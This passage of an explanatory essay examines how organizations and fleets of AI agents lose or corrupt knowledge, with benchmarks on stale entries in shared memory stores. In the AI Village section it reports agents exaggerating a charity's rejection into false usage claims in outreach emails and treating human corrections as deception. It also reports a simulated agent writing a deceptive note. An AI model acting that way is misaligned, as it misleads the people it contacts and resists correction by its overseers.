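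The study covers only one year, in a plant that never stopped. It shows that an organization can hold knowledge in a form that survives a change of staff, but not how long that knowledge would last if the line stood idle or if the workers who designed the fixes all left at once. Absences are temporary, so they don't show what happens when workers leave permanently.

### March's shared code

When an organization stores its knowledge in rules and routines, those rules can become outdated even if everyone follows them. The political scientist James March simulated this in the 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. The paper has been very influential in the study of organizations, and its result about staff turnover conflicts with the shipyard literature.

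In the simulation, reality is the set of right answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. The organization has 50 members, who never observe reality directly. On each question, a member believes yes, believes no, or has no opinion. The organization also has a code, March's name for its accumulated rules, procedures and received wisdom. The code can hold a yes or no answer to each of the same questions, but it starts with none.

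In each period, members learn from the code and the code changes in response to members. A member who disagrees with the code on a question adopts its position with a fixed probability, which March called the rate of socialization. The code may then switch to the majority view among the members who are right about more questions than it is, and a bigger majority makes a switch more likely. If the code's position is no and these better-informed members favour yes by nine to four, the margin is five. With a learning rate of 0.5, the chance that the code switches is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

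When reality stays the same, all members eventually agree with the code, and learning stops. Any mistakes left in the code then become permanent, because no member disagrees with them. Fast socialization makes the final code worse because members give up their own beliefs, including the correct ones, before the code has had time to pick them up. The code learns more from a mixture of fast and slow learners than from members who all learn at the same moderate rate, because the slow learners keep their differing beliefs for longer.

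March then let reality change. In the case he charted, each answer had a 2% chance of flipping in every period. With no turnover, the code improved for a while and then steadily got worse. Once the members all agree with the code, none of them has more right answers than it does, so nothing corrects it when the answers change. If the members reach full agreement with 90% of the answers right, the code's margin over the 50% expected from guessing then shrinks by 4% a period. The code is right 77% of the time after ten periods and 55% after fifty.

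Replacing a tenth of the members in each period prevented this decline. The new members arrive with random beliefs and on average know less than the people they replace, but they help because their beliefs are different. A newcomer adopts most of the code within a few periods but holds on to a few personal opinions for a little longer. If one or two of those happen to be right where the code is wrong, the newcomer's beliefs are now more accurate than the code and can correct it. Too much turnover does harm, since people leave before they have learned enough to be useful. But the model doesn't include veterans, such as experienced shipbuilders, who take a lifetime's skill with them when they leave.

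The model's biggest assumption is that the organization can identify its better-informed members perfectly and without effort. In a real company this is often the hardest part, and junior employees rarely get to change official practice. If the company misidentifies its experts, newcomers mostly add noise. The members in March's model also cannot check the answers for themselves. If a few of them could, the organization would need much less turnover to keep its code current, for the same reason that critical learners escape Rogers' paradox.

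*Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that forgetting can be accidental or deliberate, and that it sometimes helps. A company that can't abandon a routine from an earlier market is like March's organization without turnover.

### Reviews and software

The learning-curve studies measure skill by its effect on costs, and March's code exists only in a model. Written knowledge that people are assigned to maintain is easier to observe directly. A good example is the systematic review in medicine, a paper that combines the results of every trial on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Doctors and clinical guideline writers rely on these reviews, and any new trial might change the answer.

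In the 2007 paper *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania and colleagues measured how long the answers in systematic reviews last. They took 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 and searched later evidence on the same questions for signals that a review needed updating. A signal could be a result that changed whether an effect was statistically significant, a change of at least half in the size of an effect, or news of a serious harm or a better treatment. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. It can include reviews that were still current when the study ended, without requiring a guess about when they would go out of date.

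Half of the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 15% within one. 7% were already out of date when published, because new trials had come out while they were in press. If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, a median of 5.5 years means that about 88% stay current each year and 99% each month, which is a slower loss than in any of the three learning-curve estimates. The comparison is loose, because a signal means that something important in the review has changed, while the rest may still be good.

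Reviews in cardiovascular medicine, where researchers run a lot of trials, went out of date at almost three times the rate of other reviews. The reviews most worth consulting, those on questions where treatment was improving quickly, were therefore among the first affected. Shojania and colleagues judged the signals without asking specialists in each field, so they may have counted some changes that a cardiologist would have considered unimportant.

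Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers estimated in 2010 that researchers were publishing eleven new systematic reviews every day, about 4,000 a year. If all reviews went out of date at the rate of Shojania's sample and nobody updated them, the number of current reviews would level off at about 34,000 at that pace of publication, far more than existed when Shojania's reviews first came out. Despite decades of decay, medicine has more usable reviews than it used to, along with a great many that nobody should trust.

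Software decays in a different way, because the code itself also gets harder to work with. Meir Lehman described the pattern in the 1980 paper *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, after years of studying large systems such as IBM's OS/360 operating system. One of his laws is that a program people use in the real world must keep changing or become less and less useful. Another is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent it.

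A payroll program illustrates both laws. When tax law changes, the program has to change too, even though its code is the same as before. The programmer adds a special case for the new rule, and the next programmer has to understand that special case before adding another. After twenty years of this, a small change takes weeks. Someone can spend a month simplifying the program, but the payroll department would notice no difference.

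Lehman's law implies that a system's growth slows as it gets bigger. In 1996 Turski proposed a formula that fitted the history of one system, in which the growth in each release is inversely proportional to the square of the system's current size. Under this formula the system never stops growing, but reaching twice the size takes eight times as many releases.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, did not follow this pattern. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, published in 2000, Godfrey and Tu found that its growth was still accelerating after it passed two million lines. More than half of the code consisted of device drivers, each of which handles one piece of hardware and is largely independent of the rest, so many programmers can each maintain one driver without understanding the others. Lehman's laws generalize from a fairly small number of systems, and Linux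 suggests that the slowdown depends on how closely a system's parts are connected.

### Why organizations lose what they learn

These studies, together with more general writing on organizational memory, point to five causes.

- People leave. Turnover was the larger source of loss in the ambulance companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* describes what individual employees know as always at risk, and adds that the most knowledgeable people often have the fewest chances to learn from anyone else. The car plant shows that the damage can be small when the organization has already built the knowledge into its equipment and routines.

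- Much know-how never gets written down. According to The Systems Thinker's *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles*, a firm's databases hold only a small fraction of what its people carry in their heads. The reasons behind a rule are especially easy to lose. Easterby-Smith and Lyles, who study organizational learning, include among the things organizations forget why they set up particular systems and routines in the first place. The checklist survives, but nobody can say why step four is there, so nobody dares to remove it.

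- The world changes. Trials overtake reviews, tax law overtakes payroll software, and a new car model sets back a plant that had nearly got rid of its defects. People can remember everything and still lose this way, and March's organization does so because its members agree too well.

- Records contradict one another. In Shojania's sample, reviews whose trials had disagreed with each other went out of date at about twice the rate of the rest. A summary of conflicting evidence is less settled to begin with, and a single large trial can tip it the other way. A reader who finds two company manuals with different instructions has the same problem, usually without knowing which is newer.

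- Nobody gets rewarded for upkeep. Cochrane, the international network that publishes many systematic reviews, long asked its authors to update each one every two years, and many missed the deadline. A researcher gets more credit for a new review than for correcting an old one, and a programmer who spends a month simplifying old code has no new feature to show for it.

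## Stale, contradictory and mistaken entries, and whether agents notice them

A fleet's shared store can go bad in much the same ways as a company's manuals. Some entries are stale, like the one about migrate.sh, which was true until the engineers rebuilt the deployment system. Others are mistaken, meaning they were false from the start. If the first agent had misread the error log and blamed the crash on a lack of memory, its entry would have been mistaken.

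Two entries contradict each other if they can't both be true of the same thing at the same time. At least one must then be stale or mistaken, but the text alone rarely shows which. An agent can find a contradiction just by reading the store, but a stale entry that nothing contradicts looks the same as an accurate one. A store may have no contradictions because it is accurate or because no agent has written any corrections.

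How to repair a contradiction depends on whether the bad entry is stale or mistaken. An agent that finds two contradictory entries may keep the newer one, a rule known as last-write-wins. This works if the older entry has gone stale, but if the newer entry is mistaken, the rule deletes the correct one.

### Hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply when an entry leaves out where or when it holds. Suppose the main version of a project records log times in UTC, and one of its branches records them in local time. One agent writes "Log times are in UTC" and another writes "Log times are in local time." Both entries are true if they name their branches, but without the names they contradict each other and each is false for one version. *Last-write-wins* would destroy a useful entry here. *StateFuse*, a memory design for agents that work on separate branches, lists the other options as keeping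 both values, retracting one explicitly, or leaving the choice to the task at hand. Keeping both is right here until the developers merge the branch, which makes the UTC entry stale even if it names its branch correctly.

Some entries conflict only because of a third fact. Suppose one entry reads "The nightly backup starts at 2:00 and locks the billing database until it finishes," and another reads "Run migrate.sh at 2:30, when traffic is lowest." The two are compatible while the backup takes 20 minutes. Once the database grows and the backup takes 45 minutes, the migration fails every night. The advice to start at 2:30 has gone stale, though nobody has changed the script, the schedule or either entry. Comparing entries in pairs can't reveal this, and the length of the backup may not be in the store. Even if it is, a store of 1,000 entries contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups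 of three, so an agent can't simply check every combination.

An entry can also lose the conditions under which it was true. Suppose an agent finds that migrate.sh takes four minutes on the European database, but the store records only "Wait four minutes after starting migrate.sh." On an American database ten times the size, four minutes is far too short. The entry is mistaken because it covers more cases than the agent tested. This easily happens when a model rewrites entries to make them shorter or more general. Restoring the condition is better than deleting the entry, which would lose a correct finding.

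In other cases the store doesn't contain enough to settle the conflict, and the agent should say so and ask. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on such conflicts in a user's stored information. The models were better at recognizing and diagnosing the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking for clarification. A fleet working overnight may have nobody to ask, so it matters more that the agent's confidence is right.

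### When the replacement is already in the store

A stale entry should be easiest to notice when the store also holds its replacement. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, taken from the public database Wikidata. For example, the store receives "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question is which team he plays for now.

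Most stores search by similarity, ranking entries by how closely their text matches the question. Both sentences about Sagan match equally well, so which one ranks first is close to chance. An outdated version came first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 93% of the questions, up from 46%.

Sorting leaves the outdated versions in the results, however, and the agent reads those too. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same sentence first for every question, one that had deleted the outdated versions and one that had kept them. When the entries showed no dates, answers based on the store that kept everything were worse by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another.

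Deleting the old version when the new one arrives avoids this problem, but the software must first recognize that the two sentences concern the same fact. When it used a simple match on full names, the current version came first for 97% of questions. That figure fell to 17% when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A looser matching method raised it to 71%, and to 83% when the software also applied the method to the question and sorted the matches by date. Murshed's sentences come from templates and concern named people and organizations, so matching is probably harder for a fleet's notes on why a deployment failed.

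Models can also answer with an outdated fact when they have been given the current one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two open models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

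Both models are small, and the test was unusually hard because its "current" facts were invented. One statement gave Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, replacing the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. The stale statement therefore probably matched what the models had learned in training. A fleet of agents would face the same difficulty when a software library changes after its model's training has ended.

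### A store that is worse than none

In Rogers' model, copying left a population no better off than if nobody had copied, but in Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' *TEPA* (2026), agents with a store full of stale entries did worse than agents with no store.

The main test is a stream of 160 tasks, repeated 50 times with different random draws. In each task an agent picks a tool, and a hidden setting determines which tool works. The setting stays the same for 40 tasks, drifts slightly for 40, reverses for 40 and then changes back. The table gives success rates during the reversal.

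| What the agent does with its entries | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Has no store | 31% |
| Keeps every entry | 21% |
| Last-write-wins | 21% |
| Clears the store after a failure | 80% |
| Retires entries that new evidence contradicts | 95% |

In this test, last-write-wins failed because agents wrote an entry only when a tool worked. After the reversal, an agent that followed the old entry failed and wrote nothing, so the old entry remained for the next task.

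The researchers' own method, which scored 95%, counts how often each entry has succeeded (s) and failed (f), and estimates its reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The method retires an entry when its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five uses. Under this rule alone, an entry with 20 successes would be retired only after 49 failures, so a second rule retires an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, which can happen after a few failures. The remaining 5% of failures came mostly from the first few tasks after the reversal, before the rules took effect. Retired entries stay in an archive so that the method can restore them if the old conditions return.

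Fixed programs, not a language model, chose the tools in this test, so the 21% applies to an agent that obeys its store. A real model might start to doubt its store after several failures. A version with real files and tools gave almost the same results, but it also used fixed programs.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions from another benchmark, in which the store receives each new fact directly. The model answered 58% correctly when the store kept every entry, and 89% with either last-write-wins or the researchers' method. Simple overwriting is therefore enough when somebody states the new fact. The researchers' method does better when the agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

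The method also depends on labels that show which entries concern the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels in the tool test, its success rate fell from 95% to 78%. On questions that required combining several facts, it got 4% right, compared with 8% for keeping every entry. In a test on users' changing preferences, a version that also tried out new entries before relying on them scored 91%, no better than having no memory.

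The paper gives a condition for when a store does harm. Let ξ be the probability that an agent sees a stale entry, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the improvement that the rest of the store brings. The store is worse than none if

ξη > b.

If stale entries come up in 40% of tasks and agents follow half of them, the good entries must raise success by more than 20 percentage points to make the store worthwhile. Better models can help by lowering η, and curation by lowering ξ.

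### Changes that nobody announces

In an open contradiction, such as the one about Sagan's team, the newer entry gives a different answer to the same question. In an implicit conflict, a later observation invalidates an earlier entry without explicitly contradicting or correcting it. An agent must infer this kind of conflict from what it knows about the world.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such conflicts and divides them into two kinds. In the first, both observations concern the same fact. A user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland, without saying they have left Seattle. In the second, a change in one fact affects another that depends on it. A user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The later remark doesn't mention commuting, but a plan for next week's commute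 should no longer involve a bicycle.

The migrate.sh entry went stale because the deployment system changed. An agent might have recorded that the new system alters the database at every release, but not mentioned migrate.sh. Another agent would then have to work out that running the script now repeats the alteration.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each kind. Language models wrote the pairs of observations, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. They placed each pair in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long, in which the other sessions are unrelated. Three questions for each scenario, 1,200 in all, test different abilities:

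- A direct question is whether the old fact still holds, such as "Does the user still commute by bike?"
- A false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An everyday request mentions neither observation, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of 240. The table averages the results over both kinds of conflict. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, which isn't in the May paper, are in the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

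| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

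Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 55.2%, of any model without the researchers' own memory system. It did better when both observations concerned the same fact (64%) than when a change in one fact affected another (46%). The low scores on false-premise questions are the most worrying for a fleet, since work instructions often depend on unstated assumptions. For example, "deploy version 14 with the usual migration" is only correct if the migration is still necessary. In the copying example discussed earlier, copying made individuals right less often once they caught fewer than about 18% of wrong copies. Every model working alone in the table except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below that level on false-premise questions. The comparison is loose, because the 18% depends on that example's numbers.

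LightMem often failed even after it had found the new evidence. It retrieved the new observation for 67.8% of everyday requests but still failed on 78.6% of those requests. On false-premise questions, it failed 99% of the time when it had retrieved the new evidence. The problem began when LightMem saved the new observation. Its search at that point returned the old entry among the top three results in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update. It then stored the old and new entries side by side.

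STALE can't be used to estimate a retention rate for a fleet's store. Each scenario has one constructed change in one user's life, so the scores measure how often a system notices a change, not how often changes happen or how many entries each one makes outdated. Real changes can also be gradual or come several at once, as the researchers acknowledge. The benchmark may understate what a working agent can do, because the systems it tested had only the conversation, while an agent that doubts the migrate.sh entry can check the deployment system's code.

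### Settling the conflict when the new entry arrives

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a memory system that looks for conflicts as it saves each new observation, to show that the problem is treatable. If a user mentions a broken leg, CUPMem records the change in the user's health and then searches for older entries that it might affect, both about health and in related areas such as transport. A model decides whether to keep each entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. CUPMem answers later questions from the entries that are still active and rejects premises that rest on stale ones.

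CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini. Changes that spread to other facts were no longer harder than changes to a single fact. CUPMem also scored 76.5% on false-premise questions, where GPT-4o-mini alone scored zero. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and it relies on a list of areas of life that the researchers fixed in advance. A company could draw up a similar list of its software systems but would have to keep it current.

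The improvement was much smaller for everyday requests, where scores were 32% for same-fact conflicts and 43% for spreading ones, both below Gemini 3.1 Pro's without any memory system. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) offers an explanation. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas can assume they still live in Seattle without naming the city. Models that checked draft answers for stale assumptions caught 44% to 100% of those made plain in the question or answer, but only 6% to 38% of those in open-ended answers.

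Sun and He therefore check in the opposite direction. Their software lists the facts that have changed and tests the draft against each one. On the full STALE benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, the software scored 73.6%, against 68.6% for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so the gain came mostly from the new checking method. These scores are for the model and the checker together, so they don't show how well Claude Sonnet 5 would do alone.

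*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to a fleet. One of five agents leaves a shared task, the other four change things, and the first returns with its old notes. In the paper's example, the agent's travel itinerary was correct when it left, but its teammates have since booked a different hotel. Before the agent resumes work, the TRACE software looks for changes that might affect each note, and a model call then decides whether they do.

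The researchers adapted STALE's spreading conflicts to this setting. Compared with a baseline without this check, TRACE raised overall accuracy from 28% to 52% with a Qwen3.5 model, from 70% to 89% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 22% to 54% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The setup differs from STALE's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table above. On another benchmark, in which new entries explicitly replaced old ones, TRACE brought no consistent gain. Starting the returning agent with an empty memory gave the highest overall accuracy there, although it also discarded valid information.

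Xiong and colleagues also tested CUPMem with the Qwen3.5 model on 60 of the spreading conflicts. It scored 81% overall and 75% on everyday requests, compared with 59% and 60% for TRACE. GPT-4o-mini therefore probably caused some of CUPMem's earlier weakness on everyday requests, though the different setup makes this uncertain. CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the baseline.

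TRACE's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the number of active teammates rose from 4 to 32, though only one agent was returning each time. But on the same 60 conflicts, its accuracy fell from 73% for shorter absences to 43% for longer ones, while its token use doubled.

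## How one agent's error becomes the whole population's

If one agent in a fleet of fifty records a wrong fact in a shared store instead of a private notebook, the entry can mislead all fifty agents rather than just the one that wrote it, and some of them will then write their own entries based on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an existing error changes what an agent does, from reproduction, in which the agent also writes that influence into a new entry. Several entries that agree look better supported than one, even when they all come from the same mistake.

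### Eight old entries against one new

Suppose the billing service's store keeps a separate entry for each deployment. The eight entries for versions 13 to 20 each read, "Deployed the billing service: ran migrate.sh, waited, restarted, no errors." Then the engineers rebuild the deployment system. The agent deploying version 21 notices that the database has changed twice and writes, "The new system alters the database itself. Don't run migrate.sh." Another agent now has to deploy version 22.

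The agent searches the store for how to deploy the billing service. The eight old entries describe that, while the new one is a warning about a script, so it may rank below all of them. If it does and the search returns only the five closest entries, the agent won't see the warning. Even if all nine match equally well and chance decides their order, the warning has a one in nine chance of ranking first and a 44% chance of missing the top five.

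A majority vote favours running the script, eight to one. If each entry came from an agent that had investigated independently and was right 90% of the time, the odds in favour would be about 4.8 million to one. But the eight agents ran the script because an earlier entry recommended it, and none of them tried restarting without it. Their entries therefore count as one observation, which the warning offsets, making the odds even. That observation also dates from before the rebuild, so it isn't evidence about the new system. Only the warning is still relevant, which makes the odds nine to one against running the script.

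An agent that goes with the majority runs the script anyway. The deployment locks the billing tables again but still succeeds, so the agent records another success. The count is now nine to one, and the newest entry in the store recommends the script. Sorting by date worked well in Murshed's test, but here it puts the stale advice first, because every agent that follows the advice gives it a new date.

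### What agents do with a false entry

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of process with real models in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. In each invented scenario, six agents worked for six rounds. Each round, they read their own sources and the shared store, then proposed claims, and a rule decided which claims entered the store. At the end, another agent answered a question using only the store. They ran 100 scenarios with each of four models, three small open ones and Claude Opus 5.

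When the store held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the last agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time, but it had no other source. When the store also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers 29% of the time. In these cases, Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false value 16% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 60% of the time. With three or more false claims and one true claim, the agent gave only the false answer 42% of the time, though there were just 24 such cases.

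*MemDoctor* (2026) found a similar contrast in one agent's memory of a dialogue. Planting a wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when something did. A single surviving piece of contrary evidence therefore prevents many failures, so a cleanup that deletes the minority view as an outlier could do a lot of harm.

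Li and colleagues also tested rules for keeping false claims out. In the cases below, one agent received a false claim together with a copy attributed to another source. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the last agent repeated the false claim.

| Rule for accepting a claim | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy that looks official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
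| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Two sources, after merging near-duplicates | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Official sources only | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect knowledge of which sources are copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Merging near-duplicates fails when the wording changes, and language models reword things all the time. The official-sources rule did best over the whole test, with 6% to 9% false answers, compared with 32% to 47% when the store accepted everything, but it fails when a copy has the wrong label. Even with perfect knowledge of copying, the store rejected true claims that only a copy backed up and accepted 95% of false claims that an independent source had repeated. Each column rests on ten scenarios per model, so small differences between the rules mean little.

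The researchers then tested how much damage agents add by reading and restating shared claims. They stopped every agent except the last from reading the store. With Claude Opus 5, the number of proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per scenario, so about three quarters of the claims had come from agents reading one another. The number of false entries barely changed, at 28 with access and 27 without, so repetition produced a lot of agreement but almost no new errors.

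This result only partly supports the billing example. Agents do produce many restatements of what they read. But in this comparison every claim entered the store automatically, so extra agreement could not affect which claims got in. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether extra agreement would get more false claims past a rule that counts supporters.

### A group that agrees

Agreement among agents can also lead a model to abandon an answer it knew. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, named this after the Mandela effect, the false memory many people share that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They first had a model answer 4,838 multiple-choice questions on its own. The model then read a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer, and answered again. In a second version, it wrote a short summary of the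 discussion and later answered using only that summary.

GPT-4o abandoned 46% of its correct answers right after the discussion, and 37% when working from its summary. The figures were 27% and 3% for GPT-5, and 15% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. Summaries usually weakened the false belief, but they strengthened it in the small model Llama 3.1 8B, from 62% to 85%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter version did about as badly as its 8-billion version right after the discussion.

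One dissenting agent led two of the smaller commercial models to change about 37% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Seven agents raised this to about 56%, and the effect levelled off beyond that. Most of the damage therefore came from hearing the claim once. The dissenting agents were instructed to mislead, so these rates don't measure the effect of honest mistakes. Agents in a fleet would normally be trying to help, and would sometimes disagree with one another.

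### Habits that pass through a store

An error can also be a habit, such as writing more than necessary. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether an evaluator's bias passes from one agent to another through saved work. One agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions, and an evaluator that preferred long answers picked the best one for each question to go into a store. A second agent read the store while answering questions. Liu compared its answers with those of an agent that read answers picked by an unbiased evaluator.

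Liu measures carry-over with Γ, the smallest average shift in scores that would make one agent's set of scores match the other's, so zero means that the biased store made no difference. With perfect consolidation, which merges entries without losing anything, Γ was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10). When a language model did the merging, Γ fell to 2.03 (95% interval 0.10 to 3.30). Liu attributes the drop to summarizing, which shortens long answers and so removes most of the bias. The second interval extends almost to zero, so little carry-over may have remained.

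These numbers have no clear unit. Liu describes evaluators' scores as running from 0 to 1, and the distance between two sets of such scores can't exceed 1. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than either figure alone.

Liu's abstract also reports a Γ of 11.45 for a second bias, toward answers that cite authorities. That figure comes from a single exploratory run, and Liu acknowledges that the effect did not replicate, with all 15 controlled runs giving 0.00. The length effect appeared only in an older DeepSeek chat model. The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro did not show it, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu ran Sonnet only once.

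Liu reports that the experiment observed no safe threshold of contamination. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, goes further and describes the result as showing that no such threshold exists. The smallest share of biased entries Liu tried was 20%, which gave a Γ of 1.2, and at 40% it was 3.8. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at about 11%, so the data are compatible with a safe level below the tested range, though two points can't establish one. For the newer models, even a fully biased store had no measurable effect.

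### The AI Village

Errors arise on their own in the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work toward shared goals using a group chat, email and shared documents. The research initiative AI Digest started it with four agents running two hours a day. It has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's essay in the magazine Asterisk, *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version and continues from that.

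During a project on global poverty, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and noted in memory that future pitches should include it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organizations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people in real time and had cut manual screening by 90%. Repeating these claims added no evidence, since their only independent source was Heifer's rejection.

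On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When people told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. Their logs seemed to support their belief, because they recorded the search and the discussions about it. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that presents the episode as the moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over the authorities.

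The agents also write a great deal that nobody reads again. Kozobarich describes onboarding guides that the agents don't point newcomers to, and lessons-learned documents whose lessons they later rediscover. Giving them a search tool for the Village's history made little difference. Documents that go unread spread few errors and few corrections.

Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment, so these cases are anecdotes. They show that errors can spread among capable agents even when nobody is trying to trick them. They don't show how often this happens, or how many false claims the agents caught before anyone wrote about them. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell how much of the problem came from shared records and how much from models that exaggerate in sales emails.

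Kozobarich draws on *TerraLingua* (2026) to argue that records help a group only when its members reuse them. In this simulation, short-lived agents search for scarce food on a grid and can leave written notes for others. Agents that could write notes but not read them produced 3.3 notes each, compared with 5.3 in the main condition, and were less altruistic and more aggressive. But their populations lasted longer, about 2,250 steps on average against 1,670, which the researchers think is probably because the agents had less to process. So reading one another's notes helped the agents cooperate and build on earlier ideas, but may have shortened their populations' survival. The averages are rough because each condition had five runs.

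One TerraLingua agent also lied in a note, warning that food was sparse in the south. Its recorded reasoning shows that it wanted to keep other agents out of its way. Deception was rare in these runs, but a dishonest note in a shared store can spread as far as an honest mistake.

### When a correction travels as fast

Some products have let agents share memories before providing a way to correct them. In August 2026 Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, which gives a team's agents a shared hub for chat history, procedures, documents and code maps. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found that the documentation covers who may read an entry and which version is valid, but describes no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for settling a disagreement between two agents' memories. New entries start out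 private, which slows the spread of errors a little.

Defenders of shared stores reply that a correction spreads as fast as an error, because both travel the same way. Suppose every agent that uses a bad entry has a 2% chance of noticing the problem and fixing it for everyone. The fix then takes 50 uses on average, whatever the size of the fleet, so a bigger fleet fixes the entry sooner. If fifty agents had each written the same wrong lesson in a private notebook, clearing up all fifty copies would take 2,500 uses. When agents work in parallel, some will use the shared entry while another is fixing it. If all fifty read it at once each morning, the average rises to about 79 uses, still far fewer than 2,500.

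This argument holds if the correction replaces the error, but it fails if both entries remain and agents count entries. In the billing example, 98 of every 100 uses would add an entry in favour of the script and 2 would add an entry against it, so the correction would fall further behind every day. Some designs avoid this, such as MemClaw, the memory service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which marks an outdated entry as inactive when a newer one contradicts it. The paper's tests also measure how long a new fact takes to become visible to the agents with permission to read it, but that delay matters much less than the time it takes somebody to notice the error.

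Agents can notice an error in shared memory only if they have something to check it against. GitHub's agents could correct planted false entries because each entry cited code that they could open. Agents also need to differ in what they miss. If copies of one model share a blind spot, each may have almost no chance of noticing the error, and adding more copies won't help.

When any agent can replace an entry for everyone, a confused agent can overwrite a correct entry just as easily as another agent can fix a wrong one. If each use of a wrong entry has a 2% chance of fixing it, and each use of a right entry has a 0.5% chance of breaking it, the entry will be right 80% of the time in the long run, by the same arithmetic as Novikov's learning curve. Raising the chance of a fix to 20% brings this to about 98%.

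Agents also have to accept corrections. The Village's agents did not when people told them that their document was imaginary. Making agents more sceptical can backfire in the same way. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only on examples of resisting false claims. The model then abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers after discussions in which every other agent was right. When they added examples of accepting good advice, that share fell to 1.1%, and the model kept most of its resistance to false claims.

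Finally, a correction reaches only the copies that somebody can find. Other agents may have restated the error in different words, worked it into a procedure or saved it in their own notes. Tracing these copies would be easy if agents recorded which entries they had relied on. Li and colleagues instructed their agents to do this, but in the main set of scenarios the Qwen agents did so in none of their 78 claims. Some copies also leave the system. Deleting the story about Heifer from every memory file in the Village would not have removed it from the emails the agents had already sent.

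## Curation agents and the damage done by rewriting

An agent that corrects entries while doing another task fixes only the ones it comes across. The agent deploying version 21 can warn others not to use migrate.sh, but it has no reason to search the store for the eight older entries that recommend the script. Searching for those entries is the job of a curation agent, which decides what the store should contain.

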